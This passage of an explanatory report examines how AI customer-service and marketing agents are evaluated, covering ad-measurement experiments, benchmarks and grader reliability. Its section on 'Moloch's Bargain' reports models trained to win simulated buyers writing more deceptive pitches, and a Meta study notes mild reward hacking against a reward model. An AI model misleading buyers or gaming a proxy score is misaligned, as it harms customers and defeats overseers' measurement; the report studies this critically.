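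T-Tech compared the agent with an old bot, though, rather than with its staff. The test covered only questions about referral bonuses, and the agent could look up information but couldn't change a customer's account. An agent that can issue refunds has more ways to cause harm. Eight days is also too short to show whether customers stayed with the company.

### Failures that look like successes

A customer can be satisfied with an answer that later costs them money, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot wrongly answered that Moffatt could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline didn't accept claims after travel, and the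 chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy.

Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 and applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal disagreed and ordered it to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a modern AI agent, but the same measures would apply to one. A dashboard would probably have counted the chat as a success, because the chatbot answered the question without handing Moffatt to a person, and Moffatt trusted the answer enough to buy a ticket.

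A check for repeat contact might also have missed the mistake. Moffatt applied for the reduced fare six days after the chat, too late for a 48-hour check. A seven-day check would have caught the mistake only if the airline had connected the application to the chat. Moffatt also phoned the airline on the day of the chat to ask about the size of the discount, which wouldn't have looked like a complaint. Comparing the chatbot's answer with the fare rules would have revealed the problem immediately.

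Companies can also misjudge how much work an agent has taken off their staff. In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. According to ITPro, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The workers' union told Information Age that calls to staff were increasing and managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone. The bank reversed the decision within weeks and said it hadn't properly considered all the relevant business factors.

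The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls, because a bot can handle 2,000 calls a week while staff still get more calls than before, if enough additional customers phone. To decide how many people it needs, a bank has to look at the work left for staff as well as the calls the bot answers.

OpenAI's *Klarna*, a page about the Swedish payments company's use of OpenAI's models, lists the company's figures for its AI assistant's first month. The assistant handled two-thirds of customer service chats and did as much work as 700 full-time employees. Customers were as satisfied with it as with human staff, repeat enquiries fell by 25%, and customers resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11. The page doesn't state whether the assistant and the staff received equally difficult questions, so the assistant may have been faster partly because its questions were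 easier.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost and ended up with lower quality (Fortune, 2025). He promised to invest in human support. But a spokesperson told CX Dive that the assistant still handled two-thirds of enquiries, that response times had improved by 82% since launch, and that repeat problems had fallen by 25%.

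A drop from 11 minutes to two is also 82%, so Klarna may have been repeating its original figures. Either way, it was reporting much the same success as in 2024 while its chief executive was saying that quality had suffered.

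## Why is it hard to know whether marketing worked?

People often agree that the goal of marketing is profitable sales, but nobody can see how many of the sales it caused.

Suppose the shop from earlier emails 50,000 subscribers who have stopped buying, and 500 of them buy something in the next month. The owner can count those 500 sales. But the effect of the email is 500 minus the number who would have bought without it, which economists call the counterfactual. If that number is 475, the email produced 25 sales. If it is 510, the email reduced sales by 10. The owner can't tell from any record which is right, because every subscriber got the email.

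*Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (Lewis, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal measurement as a comparison between two parallel worlds that differ only in whether a customer sees the ad. Programmers can come very close to this by running the same tests with and without a fix, but the shop can't rerun the month without sending the email.

### Why not compare people who saw the ad with people who didn't?

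Advertisers try to reach people who are likely to buy, so the people shown an ad already differ from the people who aren't. Suppose a social network shows the shop's kettle ad to 100,000 people who have been looking at kettles, and 3,000 of them buy one. Among 100,000 other users, 1,000 buy one. If 2,900 of the people who saw the ad would have bought a kettle anyway, the ad produced only 100 sales, even though the difference between the groups is 2,000.

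If an ad is targeted at people who were already more likely to buy, the resulting bias can easily be larger than the ad's effect. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) gives the example of an ad that costs half a cent to show, for a product that earns $30 per sale. The ad pays for itself if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. Lewis and Rao calculate that if viewers were already 10% more likely to buy than non-viewers, the bias would be 600 times the ad's effect. They treat the 10% as ten percentage points, which is a big difference for most products. But even if viewers had a 1.1% chance of buying without the ad, compared with 1% for non-viewers, the bias would be six times the effect.

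Companies have relied on this comparison anyway. Lewis and Rao quote the president of comScore, which sells advertising data, who in 2008 called it "straightforward" and used it to report a 300% improvement. They point out that ads that effective should have cost at least ten times as much.

Another common method, last-click attribution, has a similar problem. It gives all the credit for a sale to the last ad the customer clicked, but someone who searches for the shop by name, clicks its ad and buys a kettle would probably have found the shop without the ad.

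### What a randomised experiment does

In a randomised experiment, the shop emails a random half of its list and doesn't email the other half. Because chance decides who gets the email, the two halves should be about equally interested in kettles, even if nobody has recorded that interest. Christmas also affects both halves. If their sales differ by more than chance would explain, the email probably caused the difference.

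This is harder with online ads, because the platform's software decides who sees each one. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta, which owns Facebook, handles this in its "Lift" tests. Meta randomly assigns some users to a control group, then runs its usual auction for every advertising slot. If the tested ad wins a slot for someone in the control group, Meta shows that person the runner-up instead. Burtch and colleagues, several of whom work for Meta, checked 3,204 of these tests. Only 0.16% of the differences in user characteristics between the test and control groups exceeded a common threshold for a meaningful difference.

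Experiments can give very different estimates of an ad's returns from the usual non-experimental methods. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports a series of experiments on the ads eBay bought on search engines. The returns were a fraction of what non-experimental methods had suggested. Ads on searches that included the name "eBay" had no measurable short-term benefit. When eBay paused them, most of the people who would have clicked the ad clicked the free link to eBay instead.

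For other searches, eBay randomly varied its advertising by region. Lewis and Rao, who discuss a 2013 version of the study, report that eBay lost an average of 68% of what it spent. But the experiment couldn't rule out a profit of as much as 16%, even though it involved tens of millions of dollars. A less famous company might also get more from ads on its own name, since its free link may not be at the top of the results.

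### Can better statistics replace the experiment?

An analyst without a control group can compare each person who saw an ad with similar people who didn't. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested this method on 663 Facebook experiments that had already measured the ads' effects. A 2019 study by Gordon and others had done the same with only 15.

They had more than 5,000 facts about each user, including age, interests, past purchases and Facebook's own prediction of how the user would respond. They tried two methods. Matching compares people who had a similar chance of seeing the ad. Double machine learning uses one model to predict who sees the ad and another to predict who buys, then corrects for both. These were the median increases that each method attributed to the ads:

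| Outcome | Experiment | Matching | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 176% | 58% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 64% | 24% |

For final steps such as purchases, even the better method's median estimate was almost five times too high. Gordon and colleagues think the main problem is missing data. Facebook chooses ads using information about each auction that platforms typically don't keep, so an analyst can't fully reconstruct why one person saw an ad and another didn't. Advertisers usually have even less data than these researchers did.

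### How many people does an experiment need?

Most people who receive an email buy nothing, with or without it, so a small effect is easy to lose among chance differences. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives a widely used rule for the number of people in each group:

n = 16 × variance / effect²

The variance measures how much purchases differ from person to person, and the effect is the difference the company wants to detect. With this many people, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. The 16 comes from those two percentages, which correspond to 0.84 and 1.96 on the normal curve: 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 15.7.

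Suppose 1% of subscribers would buy without an email, and the email increases that by 5%, to 1.05%. For a yes-or-no outcome, the variance is the purchase rate times one minus the rate, or 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The effect is 0.0005, so:

n = 16 × 0.0099 / 0.0005² = 633,600

The shop needs about 634,000 people in each group, or nearly 1.3 million in all. It would expect 6,336 purchases in the group without the email and 6,653 in the group with it, a difference of 317. Chance alone would typically move that difference by about 112 in either direction.

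With its actual list of 50,000, the shop would have 25,000 people in each group. It would expect 12 or 13 extra purchases from the email, but the difference between the groups would typically vary by 22 purchases through chance alone. The shop would detect the effect less than one time in ten. The email would need to increase purchases by about 25% for the shop to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

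By contrast, the unit test for the Django username bug needs only one run, because the code gives the same answer every time it checks the same name.

Comparing two marketing agents is even harder. Suppose one agent's email increases purchases by 5% and another's by 6%. Their purchase rates differ by 0.0001, and because the rule divides by the square of that difference, the shop would need nearly 17 million people per group. The shop may be tempted to compare the agents on clicks instead, which are more common and arrive sooner.

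### Twenty-five campaigns

A campaign can increase sales and still lose money. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2015) examines whether companies can measure their return on investment, which is the profit left after paying for the ads, as a percentage of their cost. The figures here are from the 2013 version of the paper.

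"The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising" analysed 25 experiments from 2007 to 2011 in which large American retailers and financial companies spent $2.8 million on ads with Yahoo. These should have been good conditions for measuring whether the ads worked, because the companies could randomise who saw them and link them to individual customers' purchases, including those in shops.

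In a typical retail campaign, the ads cost 14 cents per person. Average sales were $7 per person, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot. If half of each extra dollar in sales is profit, the ads need to add 28 cents per person to break even and 35 cents to return 25%. Putting these figures into the sample-size rule gives:

| What the company wants to know | Difference in sales per person | People needed in each group |
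|---|---|---|
| Did ads with a 25% return increase sales at all? | 35 cents | 735,000 |
| Was the return 25% or zero? | 7 cents | 18 million |
| Was it 10% or zero? | 2.8 cents | 115 million |
| Was it 5% or zero? | 1.4 cents | 459 million |

The last experiment would need more people in each group than live in the United States. Cheap ads make the problem worse because they can pay for themselves with very few sales, which are hard to detect.

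The median experiment's 95% confidence interval for the return was about 100 percentage points wide. If the estimated return was 20%, for instance, the true return could plausibly be anything from a 30% loss to a 70% profit. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. Nine would probably have failed to distinguish ads that broke even from ads that had no effect.

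Better analysis helps only a little. Lewis and Rao adjusted for customers' past purchases, which removed up to 40% of the variance. Even removing half the variance would narrow the confidence interval by only 29%.

They also imagined a Super Bowl ad that a company could show to a random half of the audience. They assumed the company spends 5% of its revenue on advertising and keeps half of each extra dollar in sales as profit. The company would need annual revenue of at least $2.08 billion to afford the ad, but at most $1.73 billion to distinguish a 5% return from zero, because in a larger company the extra sales would be too small a share of the total to detect. So no company could both afford the ad and tell whether it had earned a 5% return or nothing.

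Lewis and Rao warn that their results may not apply to small firms or new products, where the same return requires a larger percentage increase in sales. The campaigns are also old, but the calculation still applies wherever individual purchases vary this much and ads are this cheap.

### Learning from other companies' experiments

Researchers have recently tried to make each experiment useful for more than one campaign. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023, last revised April 2026), Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer trained a model on 2,226 experimental results from Meta. The model learns to use facts about each campaign, such as its budget, audience and number of last-click sales, to predict the effect that the experiment measured. It can then estimate the effect of a campaign that had no control group.

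The model explained 88% of the variation in results between campaigns it wasn't trained on, compared with 19% for raw last-click counts. On average, the counts were a third too high, and for travel companies about half of the credited sales would have happened without the ads. But campaigns with high counts tended to have large effects, so the counts were useful once the model was trained to correct them.

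This is consistent with the discouraging results from the 663 Facebook experiments because the model has a big advantage over the earlier methods. Those methods had to estimate an ad's effect by comparing people who happened to see it with people who didn't. The new model is trained on hundreds of experiments that show how wrong the usual measures tend to be. When it was trained on only 50 experiments, it explained just 37% of the variation.

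Gordon and colleagues also checked how often each method would lead a manager to misjudge whether a campaign had met its target. Judgments based on the model differed from the experimental results for 8% to 12% of campaigns, and those based on last-click counts differed for 12% to 20%. Last-click counts were therefore right more often than their poor predictions might suggest, though their errors mostly made failed campaigns look successful.

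Amazon already uses this approach to divide credit among ads. Last-touch attribution credits a sale to the last ad the customer saw or clicked. In a simple example from Lewis and colleagues, this method credits a campaign with 1,000 sales, but an experiment finds that the campaign caused only 900. Amazon could then multiply the last-touch counts for similar campaigns by 0.9. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (2026) also uses experiments to correct routine measurements, because experiments are too costly, slow and noisy to cover every campaign.

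### What a short experiment misses

The median campaign in Lewis and Rao's study lasted 14 days. Some ads are meant to work for much longer, for example by making people remember a shop when their kettle breaks two years later. Waiting longer would capture more of these sales but also add more unrelated purchases to the data.

Lewis and Rao show that measuring for an extra week makes an ad's effect easier to detect only if the effect that week is more than half the average of the previous weeks. If an ad increases sales by 5% in the first week and 2% in the second, the average is 3.5%, so including the third week helps only if the ad increases sales by more than 1.75% that week. An analyst can therefore have a good statistical reason to stop measuring while the ad is still increasing sales.

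An email can also bring in sales now and lose customers later. Suppose a subject line such as "Your account will close" gets people to open the email and buy something, but also makes many of them unsubscribe. A one-month experiment would count the purchases but not the sales lost over the next year because those people unsubscribed. The shop could follow both groups for longer, but it would have to wait longer for a noisier result.

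If a rival responds to the campaign by cutting its prices, it may take customers from both the emailed group and the control group. The emailed group could still buy more than the control group, so the campaign would look successful in the experiment even if the shop's total sales fell. To detect this, the shop would need to compare whole markets with and without the campaign, which would leave it far fewer units to randomise.

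Results can also go out of date quickly. When Gordon and colleagues used campaigns from 2019 to predict the effects of campaigns from 2020, their model explained 60% of the variation in those effects, compared with 81% when they trained it on other 2020 campaigns. All the experiments came from the four months between November 2019 and March 2020. Holiday shopping may explain some of the drop, but a shop faces the same seasonal change if it tests an email in December and relies on the result in February.

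### When can a platform run these experiments cheaply?

Large platforms have millions of users and software that can assign them to groups at random. Gordon and colleagues note that several offer advertisers free experiments. The median experiment they used to train their later model had 7.4 million users, with 10% in the control group. If 1% of users would normally buy, an experiment of that size could reliably detect a relative increase of about 3.4% in that rate. The main remaining cost is any sales the company loses by not showing the ad to the 740,000 people in the control group.

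This works well for a large advertiser deciding whether to keep buying a type of ad on one platform, if customers buy soon after seeing an ad and the platform can record the purchase. eBay made a similar decision about ads on its own name. A company that runs many large experiments may also learn its average return, even if it can't measure the return on each campaign precisely.

A small shop gets much less from a platform's experiments. Each experiment that Gordon and colleagues used had at least a million people in the group eligible to see the ads, and only 55 of the 2,226 results came from small advertisers. When trained only on medium and large advertisers, the model explained just 30% of the variation among small ones.

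Platforms also make it easy to test two ads against each other, but these A/B tests usually lack a group that sees neither ad, so they can't show whether either ad caused any sales. The platform may show the two ads to different kinds of people. Burtch and colleagues examined 181,890 A/B tests on Meta and found that 22% of the differences between audiences exceeded the threshold that almost none exceeded in the Lift tests.

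An advertiser that plans to keep using Meta may not mind, because the winning ad will keep benefiting from the same targeting. But if an AI agent's ad beats a person's, the agent's ad may be better written, or Meta may have found it a better audience. Advertisers can reduce this problem by giving both ads the same budget, placement and targeting settings. Only three of the 181,890 tests met the strictest version of those conditions.

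## What happens when marketing agents are tested or trained on clicks and sales?

Developers need a score to test or train a marketing agent, but they can rarely wait for proof that a campaign caused profitable sales. Some therefore test only the parts of marketing that have an agreed answer. Others use the audience's clicks or purchases as the score.

### Benchmarks that keep the checkable part

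The right answer to "What did all my ads cost yesterday?" changes from day to day. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese company Tencent, built the benchmark *AD-Bench* from requests like this, which users had made on a live advertising platform. They recorded every data lookup and calculation as experts worked through 2,000 requests. To score an agent, a program repeats the expert's steps on the latest data, and an AI judge compares the agent's answer with the result. This keeps the correct answers current, though the steps could go out of date if the platform changed its rules.

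The final benchmark has 225 requests. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 76.9% right on the first attempt. It answered 96.8% of the simplest requests correctly, but only 61.4% of the hardest, such as checking whether an advertiser's video and image ads both had an excellent click-through rate (the share of views that lead to a click). The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also one of the models tested and came third with 75.1%, so the order of the top three isn't very reliable.

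AD-Bench tests whether an agent reads marketing data correctly. It doesn't test creating ads or finding out whether they caused any sales, so an agent could get full marks for accurately reporting the clicks on an ad that lost money. Hu and colleagues also used the benchmark to improve a working agent. Over three versions, its score rose from 57.6% to 70.2%, and the share of users who gave it a thumbs-up rose from 65.6% to 88.4%. That is encouraging, but users may have liked the answers without their campaigns improving.

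Choosing who should promote a product is less clear-cut. *xbench* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used 50 past campaigns. In each, a marketing company had proposed social media influencers and the client had picked some of them. In one example, the client had $50,000 to hire 15 influencers to promote an air fryer in North America. A language model summarised the profiles of the influencers the client chose and turned them into a rubric, which an AI judge used to score each influencer an agent recommended. OpenAI's o3 came first in May 2025, with 50.8 points out of 100.

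The benchmark treats the client's choice as the correct answer, but clients chose before their campaigns ran, and the scores don't account for the campaigns' results. If a client picked a famous cook whose followers bought no air fryers, an agent would still gain points for finding a similar cook.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge leaving out much of the work in influencer marketing. Of the 12 kinds they list, they mark six as impossible to evaluate for now, including negotiating prices, writing ad copy, producing videos and monitoring a campaign's effect.

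The advertising software company Pixis evaluated more of the job by using expert ratings. *Pixie* (Vichare, Chaithanya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that analyses campaigns and recommends changes to budgets, audiences and ads. Marketing experts rated its answers on four campaigns, giving 0, 1 or 2 for each of seven qualities, such as conciseness, reasoning and factual accuracy. A version with a coordinator and several specialised agents averaged 1.63 for reasoning, compared with 1.36 for a single agent. On the broadest question, which asked for the best actions to take, the multi-agent version took about 17 minutes and cost $0.55, compared with three minutes and $0.09 for the single agent.

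The averages seem to come from only 10 to 16 ratings per version, and Vichare and colleagues call their results preliminary. The paper appeared in November 2026, but the agents ran on GPT-4o, which was long out of date by then. More importantly, the experts judged whether the advice was good, but the paper reports no results from campaigns that followed it.

### Training on clicks

Meta's advertising software includes a tool that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. The first models behind it learned by imitating rewritten ads, so they learned what an ad looks like but not which ads people click. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a new model, AdLlama, on clicks:

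1. They found past ads for which the advertiser had tried several texts with the same image and targeting. They paired the texts and marked the one with the higher click-through rate as better.
2. They trained a reward model to give the better text in each pair a higher score. The standard formula for this gives the chance that text A beats text B as 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B)), so a one-point lead means a 73% chance.
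3. They used PPO, the older RL method described earlier, to train a small language model to write texts that score highly. The reward also included a penalty for length and one for drifting too far from the imitation model.
4. They randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to use either AdLlama or the imitation model for ten weeks in early 2024.

The reward model makes this practical because it can score a new text immediately, without showing it to anyone. But it only predicts clicks, whereas a unit test runs the code. It may also have learned from some misleading pairs, because Meta's software can show the two texts in a pair to different people, as in the A/B tests in the previous section.

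The live test therefore matters more than the reward model's scores. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, about 3.3% instead of 3.1%, or two extra clicks per 1,000 views. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 13%, so the gain is probably real but could be small. Both groups used AI, so the test doesn't compare AI with human writers.

Advertisers using AdLlama created about the same number of ads, but the average number of text variations rose by 18.5%, from 16.8 to 19.9, apparently because they liked its suggestions more. This could also explain part of the increase in clicks, because Meta's software had more variations to choose from.

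Jiang and colleagues describe the gain as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they didn't report purchases or profit. They acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, which were too rare and noisy to use for training. The number of views didn't change in the test, so if the share of clickers who bought something fell by more than about 6%, advertisers would have had more clicks but fewer sales. Clicks also don't show whether the text was true or suited the advertiser's brand, or whether the buyer would have bought the product anyway.

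### Training on simulated buyers

A model rewarded only for persuading people may learn to mislead them. El and Zou (2025) tested this with simulated buyers in *Moloch's Bargain*. They gave two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, descriptions of 1,024 electronic products from Amazon and told them to write sales pitches that encouraged people to buy but stayed true to the descriptions.

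Each model wrote two pitches per product. Twenty buyers, all simulated by GPT-4o mini, read both, commented on them and chose one. Each buyer had a short biography from a collection that includes film characters, such as Dorothy from The Wizard of Oz.

El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In the simpler method, a model learned to imitate the pitches that most buyers had chosen. In the other, it also learned to predict the buyers' comments. The trained models then competed against their original versions on 1,024 new products:

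| Model and training | Contests the trained model won | Deceptive pitches before training | Deceptive pitches after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, choices only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, choices only | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, choices and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The paper's summary reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The first figure comes from the first row, where Llama beat an even split by 6.3 percentage points. Total sales couldn't rise, because every simulated buyer had to buy one of the two products. The 14.0% is the relative increase in the second row, from 2.28% to 2.60%, so the two figures come from different training methods. Qwen's deceptive pitches increased even though training barely helped it win.

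To detect deception, El and Zou gave GPT-4o the product description and the pitch. Using wording based on American consumer law, they asked whether the pitch recommended, justified or played down conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive. This caught some false claims, although the question didn't ask about them directly. For a Garmin watch case, the original model didn't mention the material. After training on choices and comments, it said the case was silicone, which wasn't in the product description.

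The 14.0% increase is uncertain because it comes entirely from one of GPT-4o's three runs of the check. In the first run, GPT-4o flagged about 18 of the original Llama model's pitches and 28 of the trained model's. In each of the other two runs, it flagged about 26 from each model. A person also labeled 20 sales pitches, and 18 of the labels matched GPT-4o's. But deception was so rare that wrongly flagging even one honest pitch in 100 would add about ten false alarms, enough to noticeably change the counts.

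El and Zou got better evidence from a second version of the experiment, in which they replaced the biographies with simple facts such as age, education and income, and trained the models again. With training on choices and comments, the share of Llama's pitches that were deceptive rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and the increase appeared in all three runs. The study is therefore more convincing as evidence that such training can increase deception than as an estimate of how much.

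Simulated buyers are a limited test because they never receive the product. They can't discover that the watch case is plastic, return the watch or leave an angry review. El and Zou acknowledge that real people might know more and punish false claims, which could reduce the deception. When 38 people compared pitches for 49 products, they preferred the trained Llama model's version 56.2% of the time, close to the simulated result. These people didn't receive the products either, so the comparison tested only whether the simulation could predict which pitch people would like.

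### AI-made marketing in front of real people

Meta has also tested a way to use a reward model without relying on its top-ranked message. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) trained a model on past experiments to predict which messages would do well. A language model rewrote human messages, received the predictive model's ranking of the results, and wrote new versions. Staff reviewed the best candidates, and Meta then sent 40 AI versions and ten human versions of a promotional email to 5.1 million people.

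The best AI email had a 45.1% higher open rate than the best human one, but the predictive model's top choice finished 43rd out of 50. The model had ranked the actual winner 19th. If Meta had sent only the model's top choice, it would have done worse than with an average human email. The model was still useful for choosing which emails to test, since its top 30 included five of the six that beat the best human email.

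Two smaller experiments found similar gains of 46.7% and 36.2%. AI wrote most of the messages in all three experiments, so it would have won all three about half the time even if AI and people had been equally good. Luck is a poor explanation for gains this large, but they measure the best of many AI attempts rather than a typical one. In the main experiment, 34 of the 40 AI emails did worse than the best human email.

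Lee and colleagues also found that more optimisation could make the messages worse. They scored the rewritten texts with a second model, trained on different experiments. One round of rewriting raised this independent score by 0.36 points, but three rounds raised it by only 0.16. The score from the model that guided the rewriting fell much less, so the later rounds were partly fitting that model's mistakes, a mild form of reward hacking. Lee and colleagues therefore used one round.

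They reported opens and similar responses but not purchases. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, did measure purchases, in randomised experiments at a large online retailer that sells across borders. Three of the experiments tested AI-written marketing or product text in late 2023 and early 2024. The 95% intervals here follow from the study's standard errors:

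| What AI wrote | Size | Change in the purchase rate | Change in sales (95% interval) | Change in the return rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 4.8 million customers | +1.3% | +2.1% (0.4% to 3.7%) | −3.9% |
| Messages sent to phones | 13.7 million customers | +3.0% | +1.6% (−5% to 8%) | −11.4% |
| Titles for Google ads | 1.2 million products | −2.3%, but uncertain | −4.5% (−12% to 3%) | Not available |

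The phone messages increased the number of people who bought something, but the experiment couldn't show whether sales had gone up, even with 13.7 million customers, because only about 0.16% of them bought anything. The true effect of the AI messages may have been larger, because only about 40% of the group assigned to them received one.

Fang and colleagues also followed returns for a year, which helps check for the problem that El and Zou describe in *Moloch's Bargain*. If the AI text had won sales by making false promises, more customers should have returned their purchases. Instead, there were fewer returns for both the descriptions and the phone messages, and customer ratings didn't get worse. Some disappointed customers may have decided that returning a cheap product was too much trouble. The retailer also hadn't trained these models to maximise sales, so the result doesn't rule out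 the problem in models that are trained that way.

The Google ad titles probably failed because the model left out keywords that matter in search advertising. Fang and colleagues note that the retailer hadn't adapted the model to this job, and that the AI titles got fewer views and clicks. Newer models might do better.

People can also work with an agent instead of accepting its finished text. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on ads for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images. The teams produced 11,024 ads in total, and teams with an agent made 50% more ads per person than teams of two people. The ads made with an agent had better text but worse images, and were more alike.

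Ju and Aral then ran ads from both kinds of team on X, where users saw them about 4.9 million times. The two sets of ads performed similarly overall. Better text tended to bring more clicks and longer reading, and better images tended to make each click cheaper, but these relationships were uncertain. The main gain was therefore that people produced ads faster. The participants were members of the public, so professional marketers might gain less or use the agent differently.

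Ad comparisons on X have the same audience problem as those on Meta. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), which reports a test of 1,152 ads made by people and AI, notes that X's software also steers different ads to different people.

### What counting can settle

A company can count which of two emails more people opened, even when marketers disagree about which is better written. If the company chose the recipients at random, there is also little room to dispute the cause of the difference. Counting opens avoids the disagreement between experts that makes Pixie's ratings hard to interpret, and a model can learn from the results.

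People can still disagree about whether email opens were worth counting. A company can also count purchases, returns and unsubscribes, but somebody then has to decide how many lost subscribers an extra sale is worth, and they can't determine that by experiment.

None of these counts will reliably reveal a false claim that customers never notice. To find one, someone has to compare the ad with the facts about the product, which is often much easier than measuring profit. Before the pitch reaches any customers, anyone with the description of the Garmin case can see that the description doesn't mention silicone.

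## How far can expert graders and AI judges replace a test?

Expert graders and AI judges can usually tell good work from bad, but they are much less reliable when two pieces of work are close in quality.

An expert can compare two replies to the customer with the broken kettle, one from an AI agent and one from a member of staff, and pick the better one without knowing who wrote which. This is called a blind pairwise comparison. The expert can also check each reply against a rubric, with criteria such as "states the amount of the refund". An AI judge can do either job faster and more cheaply than a person.

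### Comparing AI with experts

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used blind comparisons on a large scale. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks for OpenAI. Each task includes a request, often with files attached, and the professional's finished work, such as a report or a spreadsheet.

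OpenAI published 220 of the tasks. Other experts from the same occupation compared the AI's work on these tasks with the professional's, taking over an hour per comparison on average. Each model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, that is about a year of full-time work for one person, though the total may be lower because experts sometimes ranked more than two pieces at once.

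Even so, an expert needed only 109 minutes on average to assess a piece of work for the first time, compared with 404 minutes to do the task.

The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. But the tasks leave out much of what makes customer service and marketing hard to evaluate. The agent gets all the information at the start and never talks to a customer. Nobody puts its plans into practice either, so an expert could prefer a marketing plan that would have lost money.

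A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", a category that includes insulting a customer. In 23%, they thought GPT-5's work was better.

### What 71% agreement means

Patwardhan and colleagues measured how often graders agreed by scoring each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the AI's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so it is 1 when their verdicts match, 0 when they are opposite, and 0.5 when only one calls a tie.

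On average, experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. An automated grader that OpenAI built from GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time, but OpenAI still recommends using experts.

Much of this agreement could arise by chance, since two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. Chance agreement is higher when one side nearly always loses. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, so, leaving ties aside, two graders who each picked its work at random one time in eight would agree 78% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found more agreement about weak models than strong ones, so the 71% probably overstates how often experts agree about the best models.

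### The latest scores and who gave them

By April 2026 the scores were much higher. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. The results table doesn't show whether experts or an AI did the grading, so these may not be expert-graded scores like those in the original study.

They are also percentages of "wins or ties", which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists separately from wins alone. If a model wins 40 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 40, it scores 60% on wins or ties, even though it won only as often as it lost.

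Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, on the 220 public tasks. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies a panel of AI judges in place of experts. The result is an Elo rating, a system from chess in which the gap between two players predicts how often one will beat the other. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* had these models at the top:

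| Model | Elo rating | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,866 | ±26 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 1,857 | ±25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1,856 | ±27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,838 | ±23 |

The first three are practically tied. On the usual Elo formula, a lead of 10 points means winning about 51% of the time.

Ratings from different versions of the Artificial Analysis (2026) leaderboard aren't comparable. The June version set human performance at 1,000 points, and by September Claude Fable 5.1 led it with 1,853. The same model has 1,767 points on the November version, which uses a different reference point.

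The September rating also shows why it matters who the graders are. A lead of 853 points over human work implies winning more than 99% of comparisons. Experts often disagree with each other, so they would be unlikely to produce such a one-sided result. AI judges may prefer work by AI, or a long chain of comparisons between models may have inflated the lead. Either way, the rating is not good evidence that experts would prefer Fable's work 99 times out of 100.

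### When graders make random mistakes

A grader is noisy if the mistakes go in both directions, and biased if they tend to favour one side.

Suppose agent A's work really is better than agent B's on 70% of tasks, and a noisy grader picks the better work 70% of the time. Agent A gets credit for most of the tasks on which it was better, and for some on which it was worse:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58

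Its true win rate of 70% therefore reads as 58%. The same grader would shrink any other lead too:

| True win rate | Win rate the grader reports |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 54% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 100% | 70% |

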